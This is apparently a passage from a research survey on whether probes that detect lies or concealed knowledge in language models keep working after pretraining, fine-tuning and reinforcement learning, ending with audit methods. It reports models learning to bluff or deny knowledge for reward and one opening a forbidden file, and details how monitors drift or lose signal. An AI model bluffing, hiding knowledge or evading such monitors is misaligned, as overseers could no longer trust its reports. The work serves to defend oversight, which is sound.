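The two models had different training, so the probe might have responded to some other difference between them. In the Bird Labs model, the same weights produced both the lies to enterprise customers and the denials to free customers, and the probe did about as well. But the instructions differed between the two cases, and the probe might have responded to that. The probe also detected false statements about politically sensitive subjects by widely used open-weight models, so it can work on models that nobody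 built to test lie detectors.

More variety in a probe's training data doesn't always help. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on a more varied set, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Hopkins and colleagues combined several kinds of lies without improving detection of new ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues used much more data as well as probes that read more of the model, so it is unclear which of these made the difference.

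Even these probes performed poorly on the Institute's mathematics model until the researchers added an example of its poor mathematics to the conversation. They could choose that example because they knew what the model was hiding, but an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour would not know which example to add.

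## Which kinds of ordinary training weaken the signal?

Developers seldom train a model to lie, but every model goes through training that could affect a probe by accident, because each stage changes the weights that produce the hidden states. A model first learns to predict text (pretraining), then usually learns from example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and from rewards for its own answers (reinforcement learning). The evidence so far suggests that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning more often move the signal than destroy it. The clearest case of loss comes from pretraining, where the lost signal was one of ordinary error, not of honesty.

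### Pretraining

Carmichael measured how well a linear probe can predict where a model will go wrong as it reads ordinary text. Error is measured by the loss on each token, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 90%, the loss is 0.1, and if it was 1%, the loss is 4.6.

A model's confidence already predicts much of its loss, so a probe could do well just by reading confidence. To remove this part, Carmichael uses a partial correlation, which is the correlation between two quantities after subtracting what a third explains. For a probe's score s, the loss l and the confidence c, the formula is:

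```
partial correlation = (r_sl − r_sc × r_lc) / √( (1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_lc²) )
```

Here r_sl is the ordinary correlation between s and l, and the other two are defined likewise. Suppose the probe's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the loss, and both have a correlation of −0.6 with confidence. The partial correlation is then (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64 = 0.22, less than half the original correlation.

Carmichael computes this correlation from ranks, controls for the size of the hidden state and the highest probability in the output, and calls the result observability. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the controls lowered the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289, a loss of 44%. Across the 14 models, the loss ranged from that 44% to 76% and averaged 60.3%.

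The best evidence about training comes from Pythia, a family of openly released models trained on the same text with nearly the same settings. Six of its eight sizes ended training with an observability between 0.21 and 0.38. The other two, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, ended at about 0.11. Both have 24 layers and 16 attention heads, the parts of a layer that collect information from earlier tokens. A third model of this shape, trained on the same text with duplicates removed, ended at 0.10. Carmichael treats anything up to 0.15 as no usable signal, because random probes and probes trained on shuffled labels can score near that level. No layer of these models scored much higher, and replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the score to 0.17 at most.

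Pythia's developers saved copies of each model during training, so Carmichael could follow two of them over time:

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Observability at step 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| Observability around step 16,000 | below 0.15 | below 0.15 |
| Observability at the last step, 143,000 | 0.246 | 0.106 |
| Final perplexity (lower means better prediction) | 20.6 | 18.4 |

The larger model's observability had risen to 0.314 by step 1,000, so its shape didn't prevent the signal from forming. After the dip, the smaller model recovered the signal by step 32,000. The larger one recovered it briefly around step 64,000 and then lost it again. Both models kept getting better at predicting text, and the larger one ended up predicting better, so a developer who tracked only prediction quality would have missed the loss of the signal.

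Carmichael describes this as training erasing the signal, but a partial correlation can also fall if a model's output probabilities come to express everything its hidden states contain about its likely errors. A probe would then have nothing to add, even though the model had lost no information. In GPT-2, the output probabilities already expressed some of the signal. Observability fell from 0.289 to 0.211 when Carmichael also controlled for how spread out those probabilities were. With another control, a small network that predicted the loss from the final layer, observability in the larger Pythia model was almost zero by the end of training (0.003, down from 0.113). That result fits both explanations, since the final layer produces the output.

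It is also unclear which models will lose the signal. In Pythia, the affected models are the only ones with 24 layers and the only ones with 16 heads, so either feature or the combination could be responsible. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, number of heads and hidden size, yet they score 0.313 and 0.093, so something in how their developers trained them must matter too.

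An honesty check needs a different signal from this one. A model can assign low probability to the next word of a text for reasons unrelated to honesty, and a false statement can be easy to predict word by word. Carmichael's probes scored close to chance on fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.57 on three models. A model with a low observability score may also still have internal states that reveal something about its knowledge. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.091, but Kazei's probe on the same model added more than 20 percentage points of accuracy in predicting which trivia answers would be right, though the baseline left out output confidence.

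### Fine-tuning and the admission of ignorance

Fine-tuning a model for a specialised task often makes it worse at declining questions it can't answer. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, asked whether such a model has lost the ability to recognise what it doesn't know or has only stopped expressing it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. Afterwards, the model confidently answered many questions it should have declined.

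The researchers then fitted probes to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in FalseQA, a dataset in which the unanswerable questions rest on false premises. Probes fitted on the fine-tuned model had high AUCs at every layer, and so did probes fitted on the original model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one. The result was the same for full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones.

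The frozen probes still worked, so the two groups of hidden states can't have moved much closer together, and the direction between them can't have turned far. The probes' scores could still have shifted.

However, as in Xiros and colleagues' experiments on unsolvable mathematics problems, the probes may detect odd wording instead of what the model knows. A question with a false premise, such as why fish ride bicycles, combines words in unusual ways. If the probes detect that, the fact that they still work after fine-tuning shows only that the model still understands the question.

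Shi and colleagues have two other pieces of evidence. The model recovered much of its honesty after only 60 updates of training on when to refuse, which seems too fast for it to have relearned the limits of its knowledge from scratch. They also selected a small share of the model's neurons that mattered for honesty but not for the new task, restored them to their values before fine-tuning, and adjusted them to work with the rest of the network. This recovered about a third of the lost honesty on average, by the paper's measure.

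The repair worked better on some kinds of questions than others. On questions about invented concepts, the gap between the model's refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions grew from 14 to 36 percentage points. On FalseQA, where the probes had worked well, the gap shrank from 23 to 18 points. The model's F1 score on FalseQA, which combines the share of unanswerable questions it refused with the share of its refusals that were right, still rose from 57 to 68. But if half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything scores 67. On that dataset, the repair seems to have made the model refuse more often without making it better at choosing what to refuse.

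### Training on wrong answers

Fine-tuning might also strengthen a signal. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) used LoRA to make two versions of each of five models, one trained on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari then tested whether a probe could tell the hidden states of the two versions apart.

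The probe reached an AUC of 1.000 within the first three layers of four models, and 0.9997 in the fifth, Pythia-1.4B. If these results are taken at face value, training on wrong answers made dishonesty very easy for the probe to detect.

But the two groups of hidden states now came from two different models, so a probe could succeed by detecting which model produced each state. Suppose fine-tuning one version raises a single number in every hidden state from about 1.0 to about 1.2, and that number otherwise varies by only 0.01. A probe could then separate the two models perfectly using that number alone, whatever the text was about. Zolfaghari tested for this kind of difference and found that LoRA fine-tuning creates one regardless of what the training answers say. A probe could detect it with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards.

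By other measures, the direction of the fingerprint was largely, but not entirely, separate from the direction associated with wrong answers. Even so, an AUC near 1 is not evidence of a stronger honesty signal when the fingerprint alone could produce it. The fingerprint would also be useless for checking honesty in practice, because a check compares honest and dishonest replies from one model, and all of that model's hidden states carry the same fingerprint.

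The results of two further tests are hard to reconcile. When Zolfaghari applied the probes to exam questions from another dataset (MMLU), the AUC changed by less than 0.01 in four of the five models. When the original questions were reworded, it fell close to 0.5. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction is tied to how the questions are phrased. But the MMLU questions share even less wording with the originals, and a fingerprint should have survived rewording. Steering the models along the direction didn't resolve this, because pushes strong enough to change the answers also made the text less fluent.

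Zolfaghari does not claim that the models trained on wrong answers still represented the right ones. Unlike models trained to lie, these models may have had nothing to conceal, so a high AUC here wouldn't show that a probe can detect concealment.

### Truth and refusal after post-training

A probe fitted to a model before post-training may still work afterwards, depending on what the probe reads. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning and versions that had gone through all of post-training.

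Researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from true and false statements in base models and their post-trained versions. The truth directions were very similar before and after post-training, and steering a post-trained model along the base model's direction still affected how it judged statements. The researchers used the same method to find a refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and this direction changed considerably. A refusal direction from a post-trained model worked in its base model, but one from the base model had little effect in the post-trained model.

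Du and colleagues also tested where the models store facts. They had a model judge a false statement, such as one placing Seattle in France, while replacing one hidden state at a time with the matching hidden state from a true statement about Paris. If the model's answer moved toward "TRUE", that position carried some of the knowledge. For Llama, the maps of these positions before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher. Hidden states from the base model almost always worked when inserted into the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training seems to keep the old representations of facts while adding new ones that the base model can't use.

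This is encouraging for probes of simple factual truth. It is weaker evidence about "I don't know" answers, because the models in these experiments refused harmful requests, not questions they couldn't answer. In experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues, however, fine-tuning on narrow bad behaviour rotated the truth direction by about 55 degrees, so what a model learns may matter more than the stage at which it learns it.

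### How reinforcement learning can teach a model to bluff

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model which answers to give. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, and a false claim sometimes scores better than an honest attempt. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when this happens and tested whether models that learned to bluff still represented the truth.

Their main task uses small logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts, some if-then rules and a goal, and the model has to say whether the goal follows. Suppose A and B are facts, A and B together imply C, and C implies D. Then the goal D is derivable, and the model should give the proof. If the last rule is instead that F implies D, and nothing implies F, then D is underivable, and the model should list everything that does follow to show that D isn't on the list. A program can check both the proof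 and the list.

The researchers deliberately chose a reward that pays for one kind of unsupported claim:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| "Derivable", with a valid proof | 1 |
| "Derivable", without a valid proof | b |
| "Underivable", with a correct list | r |
| "Underivable", with a faulty list | 0 |

This imitates a common problem in checking code. Tests can find bugs in a program but can't prove it has none, so training may have to reward the claim "this program is correct" without verifying it.

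When the goal is underivable, no valid proof exists, so answering "derivable" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the list is correct, which happens with probability p, so it earns pr on average. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each puzzle several times and makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. If k of n answers are bluffs, the average advantages are:

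```
advantage of a bluff             = ((n − k) / n) × (b − pr)
advantage of an honest attempt   = (k / n) × (pr − b)
```

For example, suppose the reward is b = 0.6 for a bluff and pr = 0.48 for an honest attempt, and two of eight answers are bluffs. The group's average reward is then 0.51. A bluff scores 0.09 above that average and an honest attempt 0.03 below it, so training makes bluffing more common. Training should preserve honesty only if pr is greater than b.

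The starting model, a version of Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned on these puzzles, produced a correct list in 77% of attempts and was honest about nearly every underivable goal. With b at 0.6 and a pr/b ratio of 0.80, the share of honest answers fell to 85% after 20 training steps and 1% after 40. With a ratio of 1.25, the share was 96% after 100 steps. Across seven sets of experiments, which included two models that judged Python programs, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with honesty collapsed.

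Honesty also survived in some runs that started with a ratio just below 1, because training improved the honest attempts. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty dropped sharply in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Correct lists had become more common, which pushed the ratio above 1 before honest attempts disappeared. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the same average rate. The lottery did not train the model to improve its lists, and honesty collapsed in all four runs.

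Even above a ratio of 1, honesty can dip at first. On derivable goals, "derivable" is the right answer, and learning to give it there makes the model more likely to give it everywhere. Bottman and Oblomkov write the condition for a training step to increase honesty as:

```
p̃ × r / b > 1 + κ
```

Here p̃ is the success rate on puzzles where the model still gives both answers, and κ is the pull from the derivable puzzles, which is strong at first but fades once the model consistently answers them correctly. A reward for honesty can also be too large. At a ratio of 3, the share of correct programs that the two code models called correct fell from 80% to 45% for one and from 74% to 52% for the other.

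The same arithmetic can lead a model to deny what it knows. In another experiment, a model solving school mathematics problems received a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty for a wrong answer. At a success rate of 70%, guessing and abstaining have the same expected reward when the penalty is about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model learned to say "I don't know" to almost everything, including problems it could have solved. A developer who sets a harsh penalty to discourage made-up answers could unintentionally train a model to deny knowledge it has.

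### Reading the truth in a model that bluffs

Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to distinguish derivable puzzles from underivable ones. At layer 27, the probe was 99% accurate on new puzzles. They then applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. These models answered "derivable" almost every time, but the probe's AUC was still between 0.92 and 0.99.

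The threshold had stopped working, however. With the original threshold, the probe called between 55% and 98% of the underivable puzzles derivable, depending on the model. The table compares three collapsed models with two that ended honest:

| Reward | Honest answers | AUC, frozen probe | Accuracy, frozen probe and old threshold | Accuracy, refit probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, ratio 0.40 | 0% | 0.916 | 51% | 97.5% |
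| Checker, ratio 0.80 | 0% | 0.976 | 64% | 97.5% |
| Lottery, ratio 0.95 | 1% | 0.987 | 73% | 97.9% |
| Checker, ratio 0.95 | 85% | 0.999 | 95% | 98.3% |
| Checker, ratio 1.25 | 96% | 1.000 | 98% | 99.2% |

The probe classifies a puzzle as "derivable" if its score is above zero. In the models that ended honest, underivable puzzles had average scores between −18 and −9. In the collapsed models, these averages had risen to between 2 and 13, while derivable puzzles still averaged between 22 and 27. The two groups were still separated, but most scores in both were now above zero.

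This would be a serious failure for an honesty check. When the model bluffs that a goal is derivable, the probe with its old threshold also classifies the goal as derivable, so the check finds no conflict. Someone who saw only this agreement might conclude that the model had come to believe its own bluffs.

In the worst case, the scores shifted, but the separating direction at layer 27 must have turned as well. If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, an AUC of 0.916 allows an accuracy of about 84% with the best threshold. Resetting the threshold in the first row would raise accuracy from 51% to about 84%, and reaching 97.5% would require refitting the probe. The damage depended on the layer, since a frozen probe at layer 25 still had an AUC of 0.990 on the same model.

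The shift may have happened because the probe had learned to track both the truth and the answer the model was about to give. The starting model's hidden states contained both, and the two almost always matched because the model was nearly always right about these puzzles, so a probe fitted on those states could draw on either or both. Once the model began answering "derivable" to everything, tracking the answer would raise the scores of underivable puzzles, while tracking the truth would still separate them from derivable ones. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't separate the two effects, but this explanation fits their numbers.

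The labels record whether a goal is derivable, not what the model believed. Surface features probably don't explain the result, because the researchers made each underivable puzzle by changing one item in a derivable one, without changing the length or number of rules. On harder puzzles, where the original probe was only 90% accurate, the frozen probe's AUC on the collapsed models was 0.895 to 0.953. All of these results come from one small model and an artificial task. It is not known whether the mathematics model that learned to say "I don't know" still represented its solutions in a readable form.

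### Rotation and sharper separation

Another experiment with GRPO found much more rotation. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a publicly released version trained on school mathematics, using 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions. Probes fitted before and after training both separated the two types of prompt with an AUC of 1.00. But the average cosine between their directions across layers was only 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees, and the angle reached 80 degrees in the middle layers.

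Part of that angle may arise because many directions perfectly separate two groups that are very far apart, and different fitting methods yield different ones. In the original model, Nabi's difference-of-means and logistic directions both separated the groups almost perfectly, yet their average cosine was about 0.85, an angle of roughly 32 degrees. Training still seems to have rotated the direction, since hidden states for the same prompts also changed a great deal, especially in the last layers.

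Nabi didn't report how well the old probe worked on the new model, and it may have done better than the angle suggests. If d′ was 5 before training, the old probe would have a d′ of about 2.3 under the cosine rule, which is an AUC of about 0.95. The task is also very different from checking honesty. A classifier using only word frequencies in the prompts had an AUC of 0.991, so the probe may mostly have been detecting the vocabulary of mathematics problems.

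Reinforcement learning might even make right and wrong reasoning easier to tell apart. In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) took the difference between the hidden states at the start and end of a model's written reasoning. They averaged these differences separately for correct and incorrect solutions, then judged new solutions by which average they were closer to. To test the method, they used it to rank 64 attempts at each problem in a mathematics competition and took a majority vote among the top 16.

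This ranking helped two models trained with reinforcement learning, but it did little or nothing for two trained by imitating other models' solutions. Liang and colleagues suggest that imitation trains a model only on good reasoning, while reinforcement learning also penalises bad reasoning and so separates the two.

The evidence for this is thin. The competition had 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. When a reinforcement-trained model ranked the solutions of an imitation-trained one, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80.0% in one pairing and from 80.0% to 83.3% in the other, one extra problem each time. The largest gain, from 56.7% to 70.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model ranking its own solutions, was four problems. The models also differed in size and training data, and nobody measured the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

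### Loss, rotation, shift or no change

| Training | Main result | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of Pythia 1.4B (Carmichael) | The probe stops adding to the output, at every layer | Loss of what the output leaves out |
| Fine-tuning on questions (Shi and colleagues) | Frozen and refit probes keep a high AUC | Little or no loss or rotation, possible shift |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers (Zolfaghari) | AUC is nearly 1, but the probe compares two models | Unclassified |
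| General post-training (Du and colleagues) | Truth direction stays similar, refusal direction differs | Little change for truth, rotation for refusal |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards bluffing (Bottman and Oblomkov) | Groups stay apart but cross the threshold | Shift, with rotation in the worst case |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics (Nabi) | Direction turns, refit probe still perfect | Rotation |
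| Reinforcement learning compared with imitation (Liang and colleagues) | Ranking works better in the reinforcement-trained models | Unclassified |

None of the fine-tuning or reinforcement-learning results in the table clearly shows a loss. The closest is the coding experiment by Ravulapalli and Chadha, in which even refit probes became less accurate during reinforcement learning, but those probes read a list in the prompt, not knowledge from training. Ceiling effects could hide some loss. If d′ falls from 7 to 5, the AUC still rounds to 1.00, so the AUC of Nabi's refit probe couldn't have shown the change.

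The problem with both unclassified results is that they compare different models instead of following one model through training. For Zolfaghari's models, a fair test would compare right and wrong answers within a single fine-tuned model, where the fingerprint can't help tell them apart. For the reinforcement-learning comparison, a fair test would compare hidden states from the same model before and after training, on the same solutions. Fully classifying the fine-tuning result of Shi and colleagues requires only one more number, the frozen probe's accuracy at its old threshold. In one of the bluffing models, that accuracy was only 51% even though the AUC was 0.916.

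## How could the signal be preserved, or its loss noticed?

When a probe flags fewer denials after a round of training, the model may have become more honest, or the probe may have stopped working. Carmichael's larger Pythia model kept getting better at predicting text while its signal disappeared, so general performance can't show whether the probe still works. To find out, a developer has to test the probe on cases where the correct reading is already known.

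### A checkpoint audit

1. Before training, save the model, the probe and the threshold. Without the earlier checkpoint, nobody can tell whether a weak reading is new.

2. Prepare controls. Positive controls are questions the model can answer but has instructions to meet with "I don't know". Negative controls are questions it can't answer, so the same reply is honest. After training, ask the positive controls again neutrally and drop any that the model can no longer answer.

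3. Apply the frozen probe at its old threshold, and record the detection rate and the false positive rate.

4. Reset the threshold using the negative controls. If detection recovers, the scores had only shifted.

5. Refit the probe on half of the controls and test it on the other half. If detection recovers only at this step, the direction had turned.

6. Report both rates for every checkpoint, next to the number of flags in real use.

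Dingeto ran a small version of this after unlearning, when a positive control showed that the recognition readout still worked.

The audit matters most after fine-tuning. Duan trained probes for four safety-related properties on two models and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. The AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA and similar methods, but in only 1.9% after quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Across all updates, it fell that far in 57% of cases for probes for personal information and 8% for probes for refusal. None of the four properties was honesty, so a developer can't assume that an honesty probe would be one of the more stable ones.

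### A monitor that went quiet

Suppose a probe monitors 1,000 replies of "I don't know" before and after fine-tuning. It flags 84 before and 29 after. A developer can estimate how many of the N replies are false from the number of flags, F:

```
false denials ≈ (F − FPR × N) / (TPR − FPR)
```

The probe originally had a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, the estimate falls from 74/0.74 = 100 false denials to 19/0.74 = 26, so fine-tuning seems to have removed most of the concealment. The developer then runs 400 positive and 400 negative controls:

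| | Positive controls flagged | Negative controls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint, original probe | 300 of 400 (75%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |
| Later checkpoint, frozen probe, old threshold | 80 of 400 (20%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |
| Later checkpoint, frozen probe, reset threshold | 80 of 400 (20%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |
| Later checkpoint, refit probe | 144 of 200 (72%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |

The later model still answers all the positive controls when asked neutrally, so it hasn't lost the knowledge. The probe now misses 80% of the denials it should catch. With the true positive rate corrected to 20%, the 29 flags imply 19/0.19 = 100 false denials, as many as before. The refit probe flags 81 of the 1,000 replies, which also implies 100 false denials. The controls alone are enough to correct the estimate, but the developer needs the refit probe to find most of the false denials.

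If the refit probe had failed as well, the information could still have been present in another form. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, set out five levels of monitoring, each of which changes more of the original monitor:

- the original probe
- a refit linear probe
- a nonlinear probe at the same layer
- a probe at another layer
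- a separate model that judges the input or output

In one experiment, a standard method removed the linear trace of a photograph's background from one layer of an image model. The original probe then had an AUC of 0.44 and a refit linear probe had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe exceeded 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers. Someone who tried only linear probes at that layer would have concluded that the information was gone. However, success with a separate model doesn't show that the original model's hidden states are readable.

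### Where the audit can mislead

Refitting a probe requires labels that are correct for the retrained model. Instructed denials are an easy way to get them, but they may not resemble the denials that matter. Cooney and colleagues found a similar problem with lies, where probes refitted on prompted lies did much worse on trained ones. Failing the controls is therefore more informative than passing them, because there is little reason to trust a probe that misses instructed denials, while one that catches them may still miss denials learned in training.

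Results from controls on one subject may also not carry over to another. In *Represented but misread*, a probe trained to distinguish AI-written from human-written newspaper text ranked chat messages backwards, with a d′ of about −0.5 in Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Probes trained on the chat messages separated them well, so the models' internal states did contain the information. An audit for concealed biology knowledge should therefore include biology questions, even if trivia is easier to collect.

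A control can also be too easy to pass. Ravulapalli and Chadha argue that the value a probe has to find should not appear in the prompt. In a task that moves objects between boxes, probes recovered the original state given in the prompt with 54% to 87% accuracy, but the updated state with at most 29%. A control that put "Galle" in the prompt could likewise pass because the probe found the name there. Another of their tests had only 7 to 12 wrong answers per model to examine, and they had planned for at least 40, so they treat its negative result as inconclusive.

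A refit probe may learn traces of the training itself. The fingerprint that Zolfaghari found is the same throughout a fine-tuned model, but training can also change how the model processes one subject. If all the positive controls come from that subject and the negative ones don't, the refit probe can score well by recognising the subject. Shuffling the labels won't reveal this, because the trace correlates with the real labels. A better test is to give the probe questions on the same subject that the model can't answer. If they score as high as the positive controls, the probe is detecting the subject.

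Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a mapping from the new hidden states back to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the mapped states. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. But Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70, which is a low standard for a monitor that has to use a strict threshold.

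The method also treats the old model's hidden state as the correct one for each prompt. That is reasonable for a property of the prompt, such as whether it contains personal information. But an honesty check reads what the model knows, which training may have changed. A mapping fitted on questions whose answers the model has since learned or forgotten could reproduce an outdated reading.

### Making readability a training goal

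Instead of repairing a probe after training, developers could try to keep the signal readable throughout. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* proposes deliberately structuring how a model represents concepts such as deception and security-relevant knowledge during pretraining, which could make them easier to monitor. In its simplest form, such an objective would add a term to the usual loss:

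```
loss = task loss + λ × readout loss
```

The readout loss is small when a chosen probe separates a set of labelled examples, and λ sets how much weight this loss gets in training. But a low readout loss guarantees separation only on those examples. The model could learn to make its hidden states easy to read there without making them any easier to read on other questions, so a developer would need controls that were not used in training.

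Most of the available evidence comes from a related method, which uses a probe to discourage bad behaviour and then checks whether the probe still works. Fel and colleagues found that this depends on how the probe's score enters training. The score can affect the model in two ways:

```
change in penalty = score × change in the reply's probability
                  + change in the score of the same reply
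```

When developers train a model on a score computed from its hidden states, one part of the update makes the model less likely to write replies that score badly. The other part changes the hidden states behind a reply, even if the reply stays the same. Developers can remove this second part by treating the score as a fixed number when they compute the update.

They tested this on Qwen3.5-9B with an arithmetic game in which the model had to reach a target number. A file contained the target, but the model was told not to open it. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When they subtracted a probe's score from the reward, the model almost never opened the file and solved 96% to 98% of the games honestly.

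When both lines of the formula were active, the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates. With only the top line, or with a separate frozen model computing the score, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Even then, its average error rate rose from 2% to at least 10%, so an audit is still needed. Refit linear probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every checkpoint. The researchers measured these rates on transcripts from the original model, which may differ from what the trained model would write.

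Experiments on harmful replies gave a similar result. On Mistral 7B, the original probe's AUC stayed near 0.84 when its score was used only as a reward, but dropped to around 0.6 when training also acted directly on the hidden states. After 400 updates with this direct training, the AUC was 0.30, meaning the probe usually ranked harmful replies below safe ones, although refit probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. In another run, the original probe kept an AUC of 0.84 even though the difference-of-means direction turned by about 50 degrees.

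*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) applied this kind of training to honesty. It penalised Qwen3-14B for hidden states that probes classified as dishonest, and updated the probes after every training step. Honesty on the MASK benchmark rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. A newly trained linear probe could still separate honest from dishonest replies with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

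The paper concludes that this training preserves the ability to monitor the model. But when Fel and colleagues used the same method against harmful replies, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.64 in one model and 0.52 in the other. These findings are compatible because the first concerns newly trained probes and the second a probe already in use. For honesty, the new probe was tested on the same kind of instructed lies it was trained on, so the result is weaker evidence about any lies the model still tells after this training.

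Probes can lose accuracy even when they are kept out of training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compared models trained with a probe's judgments to models trained with an ordinary toxicity classifier. When the training used pairs of better and worse replies, held-back probes stayed accurate on the models trained with a probe but became much less accurate on those trained with the classifier. Supervised fine-tuning showed no such difference.

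Another option is to penalise a model for relying on a concept but leave it free to represent the concept. Fel and colleagues did this with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, while training OLMo 3 7B on preferred replies. They penalised the model according to how much its preference between two replies depended on a sycophancy direction. Sycophancy increased with ordinary training but not with the penalty, and the original direction's AUC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931. The difference between relying on a concept and representing it would matter for honesty too, since a model has to represent which answers are false to avoid giving them.

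### Lie detectors in preference labelling

A detector can also influence training without its score reaching the model directly. In preference learning, labellers choose the better of two replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the main model to earn high rewards. If plausible lies fool the labellers, this process teaches the model to lie. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies using a probe as the detector to decide who judges each reply. Replies the probe flags go to a reliable but expensive labeller, and the rest go to a cheaper, less reliable one. In models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, deception was low after training if the detector caught more than 90% of lies.

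In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) at the safety organisation FAR.AI extended this to models with up to 405 billion parameters. They used conversations in which the model has information it might hide. In one, the model has been told that a company has an activist's leaked personal data. The activist, who is planning a protest against the company, asks how the plans are going, and a truthful reply tells her that the company has her data.

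The labellers were simulated. An unflagged lie was worth 2 points, a truthful reply 1 and a flagged lie −1. The chance that the lie won the comparison was:

```
P(lie preferred) = e^R(lie) / ( e^R(lie) + e^R(truth) )
```

A lie wins 73% of comparisons when the detector misses it and 12% when the detector flags it. Overall, a lie therefore wins about 13% of comparisons if the detector catches 99% of lies, and 36% if it catches 60%.

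With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of the 1-billion-parameter model's replies after training were deceptive and escaped detection, compared with 14% of the largest model's. Better detection is one likely reason. Another is that larger models were already less deceptive when reinforcement learning began, and the researchers found that this starting point generally mattered about as much as the reward model's preference for undetected lies. They also ran few experiments at the largest size.

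The detector flagged many more truthful replies when its training data didn't match the new data. With matching data and a 90% detection rate, it flagged fewer than 3% of truthful replies in models above 1 billion parameters. Detectors trained on MASK flagged more than 30% of truthful replies in Qwen models. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a detector trained on text from other sources flagged more than half of the model's own truthful replies at high detection rates. Undetected deception often stayed low in these tests, but the expensive labeller would have had to review much of the data.

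A version that needs fewer resources penalises every flagged reply. It produced about as little undetected deception as the full method, even in a test where up to half of truthful replies were flagged. The study didn't measure how the training affected the models' other abilities.

The detector always read replies through the original model, so training couldn't shift or weaken the signal in the hidden states it used. Retraining the probe on the new models' hidden states gave similar deception rates. Using the original model suits lies that contradict the conversation, the only kind the study considered, because the original model is given the same conversation. For a reply of "I don't know", the original model's hidden states can show only whether the original model had the answer. If later training taught the new model that answer, the detector couldn't tell that the denial was false.
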